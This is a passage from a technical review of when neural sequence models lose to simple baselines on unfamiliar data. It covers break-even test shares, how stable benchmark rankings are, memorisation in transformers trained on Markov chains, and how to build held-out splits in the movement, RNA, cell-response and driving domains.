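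When two models are tested on the same cases, each group of cases has the same weight in both averages, so a model that scores higher in every group also has the higher average. The share of cases in each group can affect the ranking only if each model scores higher in at least one group.

### The share at which two models change places

Suppose that a share q of the cases is new and the rest are familiar. Model A leads by g on the familiar cases, and model B leads by h on the new ones. Then

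A's lead in the average = (1 − q) g − q h

The lead is zero when (1 − q) g = q h, which gives the break-even share:

q* = g / (g + h)

In New York, the individual chain, which counts only a person's own past trips, scores 0.981 on the most familiar trips, and the collective chain, which counts everyone's, scores 0.733. On the least familiar trips, the individual chain scores 0.065 and the collective chain 0.399. The individual chain therefore leads by 0.248 on familiar trips and trails by 0.334 on unfamiliar ones. In a test set that mixes the two groups, it has the higher average as long as fewer than 0.248 / (0.248 + 0.334) = 43% of the trips are unfamiliar. With 10% unfamiliar trips, the individual chain would average 0.889 and the collective chain 0.700. With 60%, they would average 0.431 and 0.533.

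The real test set also includes the middle bins, and Bontorin and colleagues report that these hold more trips than the two outer bins. Their results table doesn't give the shares, but the formula doesn't need them if we treat the whole published test set as one group. The individual chain leads by 0.079 on that group and trails by 0.334 on the lowest bin. If we add more trips like those in the lowest bin, the two chains tie when the added trips make up 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.334) = 19% of the total. The table in this section gives both break-even shares for all five cities.

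| City | Individual chain's lead, full test | Collective chain's lead, least familiar trips | Break-even, most and least familiar trips only | Break-even, extra unfamiliar trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.079 | 0.334 | 43% | 19% |
| Phoenix | 0.083 | 0.295 | 41% | 22% |
| Seattle | 0.063 | 0.340 | 33% | 16% |
| Boston | 0.030 | 0.404 | 23% | 7% |
| New Orleans | −0.083 | 0.431 | 18% | already reversed |

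The last column is lower because the collective chain also wins, or loses by less, in some of the middle bins. In Boston, a modest increase in visitors or newcomers could make the full-test ranking wrong.

The mixture of the two chains does better in the same calculation. In New York it trails the collective chain by 0.049 on the least familiar trips but leads it by 0.160 overall, so the collective chain would catch up only if extra unfamiliar trips made up 77% of the total. The recurrent network in the earlier preprint leads the collective chain by 0.146 on the full test, but would lose that lead if extra unfamiliar trips made up 37%.

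### A reversal that hardly matters

Luca and colleagues found that the Markov chain also beat STAN, the best network, on the least familiar trips in Porto, as measured by Jaccard similarity, but only by 0.010. In the next bin, STAN leads by 0.305 to 0.258. If all trips came from these two bins, the chain would have the higher average once 0.047 / 0.057 = 82% of them were in the least familiar bin. If the other trips instead resembled the full test set, where STAN leads by 0.144, that share would rise to 94%. Few taxi companies have such a high share of unfamiliar trips, so STAN remains the better choice.

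How a model will be used matters as much as the size of the reversal. On the RNA benchmark built from 170,083 sequences, the largest RiNALMo model leads RNAfold by 0.46 on the ordinary test and trails it by 0.08 on unfamiliar RNAs. The two would therefore tie on average if 85% of the inputs were unfamiliar, a break-even share similar to Porto's. But biologists need these predictors mostly for new families, so their share of unfamiliar RNAs is close to 100%, which favors RNAfold.

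Mistakes on new cases may also do more harm. If a miss on a new case does c times as much harm as a miss on a familiar one, the break-even share becomes g / (g + c h). With c = 3, it falls from 43% to 20% for the two New York chains and from 82% to 61% in Porto.

### Near-ties and the mix of a benchmark

The formula also shows which rankings could easily change. If one model leads another by one percentage point overall but trails by ten points in some group, enlarging the test set by a tenth with cases from that group would erase the lead. Similarly, in research on language models, which are also deep sequence models, changing the mix of test cases usually preserves the overall order, but it reorders models with nearly equal scores and sometimes changes which model ranks first.

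*BenchScope* (2026) ranks models by their average score over six benchmarks, then repeats the ranking with random weights on the benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models ranked first at least once. When the random weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials. Removing one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, dropped the original leader to fourth, even though the overall order stayed almost the same (a Kendall correlation of 0.946, where 1 means an identical order).

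*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, finds a milder effect. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B last under every mix tested, but GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth when the researchers left out one set of cases taken from Reddit. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varies the mix of school and professional subjects, and also finds that individual ranks and pairwise preferences shift even when the overall order stays roughly the same.

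Rankings are least reliable when models nearly tie. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) keeps only the half of each benchmark's questions that least favour one family of models over another. On four of the benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models that were within one point of each other. Random halves of the same makeup also reversed many pairs, but the share was 17 to 29 percentage points lower, so chance explains only part of the effect.

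### When a ranking survives new data

A model can score far worse on new data and still keep its rank. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They built four new test sets from fresh Wikipedia passages, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The models' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while human scores fell by at most 3.0. The order of the models mostly held, and a straight line fitted to the old and new scores explained 99%, 97%, 90% and 89% of the variance on the four sets, respectively.

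Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in image recognition across more than 3,000 trained models. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, a line fitted to accuracy on the original test set explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on a remade one. Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and other classical methods fell on the same line as the networks. If the same held for sequences, a simple baseline that trailed a network on familiar data would also trail it on new data, and no break-even share would exist.

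The line appears after a rescaling called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

In the simulation that illustrates their theory, the slope s is 0.7. Models with 90% and 95% accuracy would then fall to about 82% and 88% and keep the same ranking. The theory assumes that the change in the data is unrelated to what the models learned. Some real changes do not follow this pattern. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

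Later studies found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes goes with lower accuracy on new data. In those cases, researchers who select models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions for this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They gave half of the satellite images in a training set wrong labels and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every wrong label, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on new ones. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when training stopped before the fit was perfect. In a simulation with some wrong labels, more training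 data raised accuracy on familiar cases and lowered it on new ones.

The benchmarks may also be too easy to show a reversal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that in most popular benchmarks, models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on new data because the shortcuts they learn do not lower their accuracy there. They recommend using data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The movement study includes pandemic data. The individual chain beat the collective chain in four of the five cities on ordinary trips, but lost in all five in March and April 2020.

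In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals inside benchmarks where models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data overall. Their method searches for the subset of new cases on which accuracy is most inversely related to accuracy on familiar data. The only sequence task they tested was deciding whether online comments are toxic. Across 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, about 25,000 of the 52,823 test comments formed such a subset. The researchers chose the subset with one group of models and checked it on others, so the reversal isn't just noise. But because they chose it by how models behaved on it, not by a property that a user could recognise beforehand, the result proves that an average can hide a large reversal without showing when to expect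 one. In the preprint, they wrote that the overall pattern is "often" an artifact of averaging. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote that it "can be", which is the safer claim.

The movement data give more direct evidence about simple baselines. In the results of Luca and colleagues, the five networks rank in the same order on the least familiar trips as on the full test set in all 15 combinations of dataset and overlap measure, apart from one tie. But in Porto, the Markov chain ranks last of the six models on the full test set and first on the trips that are least familiar by Jaccard overlap. A leaderboard could therefore rank the networks correctly against each other and still mislead readers about whether any of them beats the Markov chain. Five networks with related designs are a small sample, though, and neither the SQuAD study nor the study of toxic comments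 was designed to compare networks with a simple baseline.

There is also no reliable way to estimate the loss without labelled examples of the new data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs, using 29 datasets, two of them text. Most of the methods worked on images with artificial blur or noise but generally failed when the data had changed naturally.

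### Uncertainty in small groups

Scores for separate groups reveal reversals, but each group has fewer cases than the whole test, so its score is less certain. Suppose a group has 200 cases and a model gets 10 of them right, which is 5%. The standard error is

√(p (1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 2.0% to 8.0%, but this approximation is poor with so few successes. An exact calculation gives 2.4% to 9.0%, so the true accuracy could be about half or nearly twice the measured one. The SQuAD study's new Wikipedia test had 7,938 questions, and its scores had an average margin of error of only 0.6 points.

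A second model that gets 16 of the same 200 cases right scores 8%, but the strength of the evidence that it is better depends on which cases it solved. If it solved the first model's 10 cases and six more, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If the two models solved none of the same cases, the p-value is 0.33. Published tables rarely show how much the models' successes overlap.

The reversal in New York would be clear even with only 200 cases, where the gap of 0.334 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. Porto's gap of 0.010 would need about 7,400 cases to be distinguishable from zero, or fewer if the chain and STAN tend to succeed on the same trips. The whole Porto test set has about 18,800 trips. If the lowest bin held 1,000 of them, the chain's true lead could be anywhere from −0.017 to 0.037. The break-even share could then be as low as 56%, or there might not be one.

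These margins assume that the cases are independent. If the 200 cases come from 20 people with ten each, and results from the same person correlate at 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent cases. The standard error then roughly doubles to 0.03. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checks for this in SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by resampling whole code repositories instead of single tasks. This changed which models belonged to the leading group in some versions of the benchmark, although one version had only three repositories to resample.

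Giving every group the same weight can make the problem worse, because a group with one case then counts as much as a group with fifty. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) scores search systems separately on each of 52 criminal charges and averages the results. On that average, the RoBERTa model moved ahead of BGE-M3 by 0.0083. But 21 of the charges had fewer than three queries each, and RoBERTa was behind by 0.0056 on the other 31.

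## Why a network can lose to a simple model on new sequences

A network can do worse than a simple model on new sequences for five main reasons. It may memorise its training data, be too flexible for the amount of data it has, lack information pooled from other people or groups, lack knowledge built into the simple model, or learn from an objective that rewards an average guess. Experiments that change one factor at a time support each reason, though not in every field. The researchers may also have trained the network badly, in which case the result is weak evidence about networks in general.

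### Transformers trained on a fixed set of Markov chains

The clearest evidence that memorisation can make a network lose to a simple model comes from artificial data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) generated between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains with ten states each and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state. They generated fresh sequences of 512 states at every training step, so the network almost never saw the same sequence twice. It could still memorise the chains by storing their transition tables in its weights. They then tested the network on sequences from both the training chains and new ones.

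A network can solve this task in two ways. One is to count the transitions in the sequence so far, as a smoothed Markov table does:

P(j follows i) = (1 + times j followed i) / (k + times i occurred)

Here k is the number of states. The other is retrieval, in which the network works out which stored chain probably produced the sequence and uses that chain's table:

P(j follows i) = Σ (probability that the sequence came from chain n) × (chain n's probability of j after i)

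Suppose the states are sunny and rainy days, and the training set has two chains. In chain A the weather stays the same with probability 0.9, and in chain B with probability 0.5. In the new chain the weather changes with probability 0.9.

| Sequence so far | Next day | True probability | Counting | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sunny days, from chain A | sunny | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Nine alternating days ending in sun, from the new chain | rainy | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

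Retrieval is more accurate on the training chain because it needs only enough data to tell A from B. On the new chain, it settles on B and keeps predicting 0.50 however long the sequence gets, while the prediction from counting approaches 0.90. A network that retrieves will therefore lose to a simple count table on new chains.

Park and colleagues' networks made this switch during training. With 128 training chains, the error on both familiar and new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps. It then rose again on the new chains only, so tracking the familiar chains alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers fitted the network's predictions as a weighted mixture of counting, retrieval and cruder versions of both that ignore the order of the states. The mixture fitted almost perfectly, and its weights shifted from counting to retrieval as training went on. Weights fitted only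 on sequences from the training chains also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise.

When the network's embedding size was four times larger, counting appeared only with 16 times as many chains. When the chains had two states instead of ten, which made them easier to store, retrieval remained dominant even with 2,048 chains.

### What decides between counting and memorising

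In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds in the same kind of experiment. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never learned to count transitions. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, it counted first and memorised later. Above that, they expect it to count for as long as training continues. They extrapolated the upper figure from how long the counting phase lasted with fewer chains. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

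The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two solutions. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the chain's identity into a prediction lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten.

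They also traced how the network does each job. When the network counts, its first attention layer copies each state's predecessor, and its second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. When it memorises, it averages over all pairs of neighbouring states to get a summary that identifies the chain. When they replaced this summary with one from a different sequence, the network predicted according to that sequence's chain.

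A network can learn the general solution first and then switch to memorising. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising is more accurate on the training tasks, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. Early in training, the network uses the simpler solution. As training continues, the accuracy advantage of memorising counts for more and the network switches, though it does so later when there are more tasks to store. Their formula for this trade-off has three fitted parameters and closely matched transformers' predictions on three other tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification.

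The effect of network size is less clear. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) report in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* that a transformer estimates transitions from context instead of memorising only above a certain size and amount of training data. Park and colleagues found that a wider network memorised more readily. These findings can both be true if a network needs a minimum size to build the counting circuit and growing beyond that size makes memorising easier, but neither study tests this.

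These experiments show that memorisation can make a network lose to a count table on new sequences, even when the network has never seen a sequence twice. They don't show how often this happens with real data, because people's routines are not random tables and most real networks have many more than two layers.

### An audit of memorisation in movement models

Kouam and colleagues looked for memorisation in real movement data. For each of 2,000 training trajectories, each three days long, they collected unseen trajectories with a similar pattern of movement in other places. They then ranked the training trajectory among these by the probability the model gave it:

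preference = rank of the training trajectory / number of reference trajectories

A trajectory that ranks fifth against 100 references has a preference of 0.05, and a lower preference means more memorisation. If a model treated training and reference trajectories alike, about 10% of the training trajectories would rank in the top tenth. For a basic LSTM, a type of recurrent network, 67% ranked there on phone records from Shenzhen, 21.8% on records from Shanghai and 88.9% on YJMob100K, the Japanese dataset. The table gives the mean preference for seven models on the Shenzhen data and how often each model's first guess was right.

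| Model | Mean preference, Shenzhen | First guess right, Shenzhen | First guess right, YJMob100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-Flashback | 0.05 | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| LSTM, 72 hours of input | 0.07 | 90.0% | 18.8% |
| LSTM, 24 hours of input | 0.10 | 89.7% | 18.2% |
| DeepMove, history averaged | 0.22 | 92.4% | 18.1% |
| Second-order Markov chain | 0.25 | 91.3% | 22.5% |
| DeepMove, attention to history | 0.28 | 92.7% | 20.2% |
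| LSTPM | 0.32 | 86.5% | 15.5% |

The Markov chain ranks in the middle for memorisation, so memorisation alone doesn't separate networks from simple models. Size doesn't separate them either, since Graph-Flashback has the smallest hidden state, with ten numbers, and the strongest memorisation.

Kouam and colleagues also report that the trajectories a network memorised most were those whose references it predicted worst, and they conclude that memorisation harms accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure memorisation. Their score here is the model's score for the training trajectory minus its average score for the references, and they measure accuracy on the same references. References that are hard to predict therefore raise the memorisation score and lower the accuracy, whatever the network has memorised. The network may also predict some references badly because they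 pass through places that the 2,000 training trajectories rarely visited.

A second test changed only four hours of a trajectory, for example by substituting the same person's movements during those hours on another day. In Shenzhen, the LSTM rarely favoured the true version. It seems to have retained more about which places people visit than about the order of their movements over a few hours.

On YJMob100K, the Markov chain beat every network. Its top five guesses included the right place in 38.1% of cases, compared with 25.3% for the best network. Memorisation may contribute to this result, but so may the small training set, which has only 2,000 trajectories for a region with about 30,000 locations.

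### Too little data for a flexible model

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Noise is the variation that no model can predict. A flexible model such as a large network usually has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but with little data it also fits chance patterns in the training set and so has high variance. A simple model usually has more bias and less variance.

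Suppose 60% of the ships at one junction turn north, while the average over all junctions in the region is 50%. An estimate from n ships at this junction has no bias and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / n = 0.24 / n. The regional average, based on thousands of ships, has almost no variance but a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01. With ten ships, the local estimate has an expected squared error of 0.024, so the regional average is better. The local estimate becomes better once it uses more than 24 ships.

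A study of real ships varied the amount of data directly. Fore, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Spatiotemporal Trajectory Prediction via State-Conditioned Transition Sampling*, compared a lookup table with TrAISformer, a transformer with 57.4 million parameters, on ship positions in Danish waters. The table stores up to 150,000 past transitions, each with a ship's position, speed, bearing, hour and weekday, and where the ship was an hour later. To predict a new ship's course, the method finds similar past ships and weights them by five factors multiplied together. For speed, the factor is

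exp(−(difference in knots)² / 2)

If a past ship was at the same spot, on the same bearing and weekday, but travelling two knots faster and six hours later in the day, its weight is 0.135 × 0.607 ≈ 0.08 times that of a perfect match. The method has no learned parameters, but the researchers chose the widths of these factors and assumed that ships in similar states go to similar places.

Each method made 16 forecasts of the next three hours for each of 290 ship trajectories from December 2019. Its score is the average distance in kilometres between the closest forecast and the true course.

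| Share of training data | Lookup table | Transformer | Transformer's error as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.32 | 2.80 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 2.85 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.34 | 5.16 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2.45 | 7.14 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 3.54 | 14.87 | 4.2 |

The lookup table's lead grows from small to large as the data shrink, as we would expect if the transformer had high variance. But the paper doesn't say whether the smaller runs also lasted 50 passes through the data, as the full run did. If they did, the transformer made about a hundredth as many updates on 1% of the data as on the full data, and some of its error may come from too little training.

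The score also favours the lookup table because it deliberately spreads its 16 forecasts over different routes, while the transformer draws its forecasts independently. In the main test, on 1,481 trajectories with the full training data, the top-ranked forecast from this version of the lookup table was off by 13.39 km on average, compared with 9.51 km for the transformer. A version that searches for the single most likely route had an average error of 9.13 km. Fore and colleagues call this the best result, but a recurrent network with 402,000 parameters had an error of 9.05 km in the same results table. At one hour ahead, the transformer led with an error of 2.18 km, against 2.31 km.

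The test ships sailed in the same waters as the training ships, so the study is about scarce data rather than new kinds of route. Fore and colleagues note that their method can't predict a rare manoeuvre, such as a turn that fewer than 1% of past ships made at that spot.

### Information from other people

Pooling reduces variance at the cost of some bias, and a mixture can do better than either source alone. For the junction, the best weight on the local estimate is

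n / (n + 24)

where 24 is the variance of one ship's choice (0.24) divided by the squared gap between the junction and the region (0.01). With ten local ships the weight is 0.29, and the expected squared error falls to 0.007, compared with 0.024 for the local estimate and 0.010 for the regional average. The weight on local data rises with the number of ships, which the entropy rule in the movement study doesn't ensure.

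That study is still the best test of missing pooled information. Bontorin and colleagues' individual and collective chains differ only in whose trips fill the table, and on the least familiar trips in New York the collective chain was right about six times as often as the individual chain. In the preprint, the mixture's typical weight on personal records was also lower for unfamiliar trips, partly because many of them started from places the person had never left before.

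The test doesn't show whether the recurrent network failed because it lacked pooled information or because it didn't use it. Bontorin and colleagues could have tested this by giving the network the collective probabilities as an input, but they don't report doing so.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues provide a second direct test, though only of a simple model. Their linear model improved when they took its gene descriptions from another cell line.

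### Knowledge built into the simple model

Some simple models contain facts that a network has to learn from data, such as the measured energies in RNA folding programs.

Luca and colleagues tested this for movement with a reranker that added rules about distance and habit, and all five networks improved on the least familiar trips. Two of the networks, ST-RNN and STAN, already used distance, so giving a network the relevant information may not be enough. The reranker also learned from thousands of examples how to weigh its inputs, so some of the improvement may come from this extra training.

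The test on cells is cleaner because Cole and colleagues kept the predictor fixed and changed only the description of each gene. Descriptions based on known gene interactions led to better predictions than those from scGPT.

The evidence on RNA is less direct because the hybrid model MXfold2 differs from other models in many ways, so its uneven results don't isolate the effect of the energies. A direct test would remove the energies from a hybrid model, retrain it and compare the two versions on new RNA families.

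### Objectives that reward an average guess

Many networks that predict a quantity learn by minimising squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose silencing half the genes raises a protein's level by 2 units, silencing the other half lowers it by 2, and the network can't tell which kind a new gene is. If it always predicts +2, it is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is 8. If it always predicts 0, it is never right, but its average squared error is 4. Training therefore pushes it towards 0.

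Researchers call this mean collapse. It should be worst for unfamiliar inputs, where the network has the least information. Mejia and colleagues tested the cause by retraining GEARS on their weighted error, which greatly improved its predictions for unseen gene pairs.

*Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a model called ADAPERT that uses a graph of known relations between genes. On 272 alterations in K562 cells, its weighted error was 3.0% lower than the next best model's on the genes that responded and 1.8% lower on the rest. The paper attributes this to less mean collapse, but the evidence is weak because the gains are small and the unweighted error fell by about the same amount for both groups (4.6% and 4.7%).

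Mean collapse explains why a network would tie with the average response, but not why seven networks lost to the additive rule. It also matters less for networks that predict the next place or product, because they assign each option its own probability. When several options are plausible, they spread probability over them instead of predicting an average that matches none of them.

When TrAISformer makes a single forecast of a ship's position, it chooses the most likely latitude and longitude separately. Where a route forks, it may combine the latitude of one branch with the longitude of the other and put the ship where no ship sails. Fore and colleagues offer this as a reason for its errors but don't test this explanation.

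### Gaps that better training closes

A network may also lose because researchers trained it poorly. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2025) looks at Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 items. Transformers had done badly on it, so researchers had designed new architectures such as S4, which replaces attention with a linear recurrence. Amos and colleagues first trained each network to fill in missing items in the task's own training data, then trained it on the task itself, without adding outside data.

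| Model | Average accuracy, trained from scratch | Average accuracy, pretrained on the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original small version | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| Transformer, larger version | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

Pretraining shrank the gap between the larger transformer and S4 from 11.8 points to 0.5. The gain remained when both training methods used the same amount of computing, and it was larger when data were scarcer. Pretraining also made up for missing built-in knowledge. A plain linear recurrent network without S4's special design rose from about 77% to 83% on four of the tasks, close to pretrained S4 at about 84%. But on raw speech, the pretrained transformer scored 86.1% and S4 95.1% when each could use only past input.

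The study compared two deep networks on ordinary test sets. It therefore shows that comparisons between architectures can reflect how researchers trained the models, but not that pretraining would fix a network's poor performance on new kinds of sequence.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) tested new kinds of input in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, but for choosing actions rather than predicting sequences. Four earlier papers had found that short programs with readable rules handled new situations better than neural networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues changed how the networks were set up and repeated the comparisons.

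One of the tasks is a simulated car race. At each moment the car earns

β × (speed along the track) − (sideways speed) − (speed × distance from the centre line)

With the original β of 1, networks trained on one track crashed on every new one, while the programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped because they drove more slowly, so they cut β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. Only 13 of 30 training runs on the easier track then produced a network that could finish a lap. Of those 13 networks, ten finished one new track and nine finished the other. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 runs produced a network that could finish a lap, but all four networks finished both new tracks.

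In another set of tasks, an agent moves around a grid. The earlier network took the whole grid as input, but the program took only the cells next to the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network these same inputs as the program, plus the agent's last action. The agents trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, and the table shows their average scores on 100 × 100 grids, where 1 is the maximum.

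| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Simpler network, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The program's advantage came from its input, not from being a program. The collective Markov chain may likewise benefit from its limited input, since it uses only the current place and so can't rely on a familiar routine. Training a recurrent network on the current place alone would test this.

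Better training did not fix every failure. When the agent had to drive out of a parking space tighter than any in training, the networks succeeded in 18% of attempts, down from 86% in training, and the programs succeeded in 16%. In a maze with few walls, a program written by a language model found the shortest path on grids of any size, while the network failed even on the small training grid. The maze comparison is uneven because the program could jump between distant cells as it searched, and the language model that wrote it had probably seen many standard search algorithms.

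Poor training also affected results in recommendation and forecasting. SASRec improved with a better training objective and Informer with better preprocessing. But more training isn't always better, as the Markov chain experiments show.

### Causes and fields

In the table below, "tested" means a study in that field changed the factor, kept most other things fixed and measured the result. The factor may still explain only part of the loss. "Conjecture" means the results fit the explanation but no study has isolated the factor, and a dash means there is no particular reason to suspect the factor.

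For RNA, the tests were retraining UFold on more varied structures and checking for overlong training on the 5S family. For time series, the memorisation test covered only rainfall. For recommendation, the test of built-in knowledge was switching TIGER to coarser product codes.

| Cause | Movement | RNA folding | Cell responses | Time series | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | conjecture | conjecture | conjecture | tested, small effect | conjecture |
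| Too little data | tested on ships | tested | conjecture | conjecture | conjecture |
| Missing pooled information | tested in Markov chains | – | tested in a linear model | – | – |
| Missing built-in knowledge | tested | conjecture | tested | conjecture | tested |
| Objective that rewards the average | – | – | tested | conjecture | – |
| Poor training | conjecture | tested in part | conjecture | tested | tested |

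## Splits and baselines that expose the problem

To find out whether a network loses to a simple model on new sequences, researchers can hold out the kind of data that will be new when the model is used, run several baselines on the same test cases and report scores for each group of cases. These steps need little computing, but defining the groups without using the answers and comparing the models fairly are harder.

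### A procedure

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use. It may be new people, a later period, an unstudied RNA family or a new combination of familiar parts.
2. Split the data so that the test set is new in the same way. Hold out whole people, families or genes, or train on earlier records and test on later ones. If both the people and the period will be new, hold out both. For a pretrained model, start the test period after its training data end. Keep a random split of the same size for comparison.
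3. Make the validation set, which you use to choose settings, new in the same way as the test set. When Park and colleagues trained networks on Markov chains, a validation set of familiar chains would have missed the rise in error on new ones.
4. If you can't hold out whole groups, sort the test cases by their overlap with the training data. Calculate the overlap from the history alone, without the item to be predicted.
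5. Run a ladder of baselines, from a constant up to a pooled pairwise or linear model, on exactly the same cases as the network.
6. Tune every model with the same effort, for example 30 trial configurations each, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
7. Scramble the order of the test histories and score the models again, to see whether order matters in this dataset.
8. For each group, report the number of cases, the number of independent people or families behind them, every model's score, and an interval for the network's lead over the strongest baseline. Pick that baseline on the validation set, because the best of five on the test set will look better than it is.

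### Splits by person, date and similarity

The way data is split can decide whether a model looks useful. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan et al., 2026) predicts the severity of people's post-traumatic stress symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 5, from transcripts of their daily video diaries. The paper splits diaries from 20 people in three different ways, each with 1,008 diaries for training and 421 for testing. The model is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with a final layer fitted to this task. The baseline always predicts the average training score. The table gives the mean absolute error.

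| Split | Language model | Average training score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| New people | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days, same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

Under the random split, the model could learn what each person sounds like and how severe their symptoms usually are. On new people, it did worse than predicting a constant, but the 421 diaries correspond to only about six people. In the full dataset of 238 people, language models that used a compressed version of the text did better than predicting the average on every split, including the one with new people, although their task was to predict the next day's score. A model that fails on new people may just need training data from more people.

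Ganesan and colleagues also separate differences between people from changes within each person, which a pooled score mixes. Suppose Ana's true scores on two days are 3 and 4 and Ben's are 1 and 2, and a model predicts 3.5 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben on both days. The pooled correlation is 0.89, although the predictions miss every day-to-day change. A between-person score compares each person's average prediction with their true average, which gives an error of zero here. A within-person score measures the error in each person's record and then averages over people, which gives 0.5. On later days from the same people, Ganesan and colleagues' model had a between-person correlation of 0.96 and a within-person correlation of 0.30, so it was much better at identifying who was ill than when. A better baseline for that split would be each person's own past average, which captures the same differences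 between people.

The usual way to hold out groups of biological sequences is to cluster similar ones and keep each cluster on one side of the split. *GRIMM* (Babjac and Hoarfrost, 2026) did this for an enzyme benchmark, clustering proteins that share about half of their amino acids. One test set has 24,617 sequences with functions that also occur in training, and the other has 420 sequences with functions that don't. CLEAN, an existing enzyme predictor, had an F1 score of 0.859 on the first set and 0.619 on the second. The second score is hard to interpret, because a classifier that chooses among its training labels would get all 420 sequences wrong.

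Clustering reduces the similarity between training and test data but doesn't remove it. Among pairs that could be aligned, similarity between the first test set and the training set averaged 38.8%, compared with 42.7% for a random split. An average over pairs is also a poor measure of memorisation, which depends on the closest training sequence. Because Babjac and Hoarfrost assign clusters separately for each function, a cluster whose members have different functions could end up in both the training and test sets. As the RNA results showed, a sequence filter also misses relatives that share a fold but little of their sequence. Where experts have already defined families or clans, holding those out is safer.

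### Re-splitting a driving dataset

Researchers can create several kinds of novelty from one dataset. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) does this for models that predict the paths of vehicles. A characterisation function, c, describes each traffic scene by some property, and a splitting function, f, uses that description to decide which scenes to hold out. Changing c changes the kind of novelty, while the data and the scoring stay the same.

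They applied it to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways:

- c counts the road users that have no influence on the car, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the most. The test versions of these scenes leave those road users out, which should not change a good prediction.
- c scores how dangerous the scene is for the car, and f holds out the top 15%.
- c turns the road map into a graph and summarises its shape, and f holds out the most distinct clusters of road layouts, which are mostly long straight roads.

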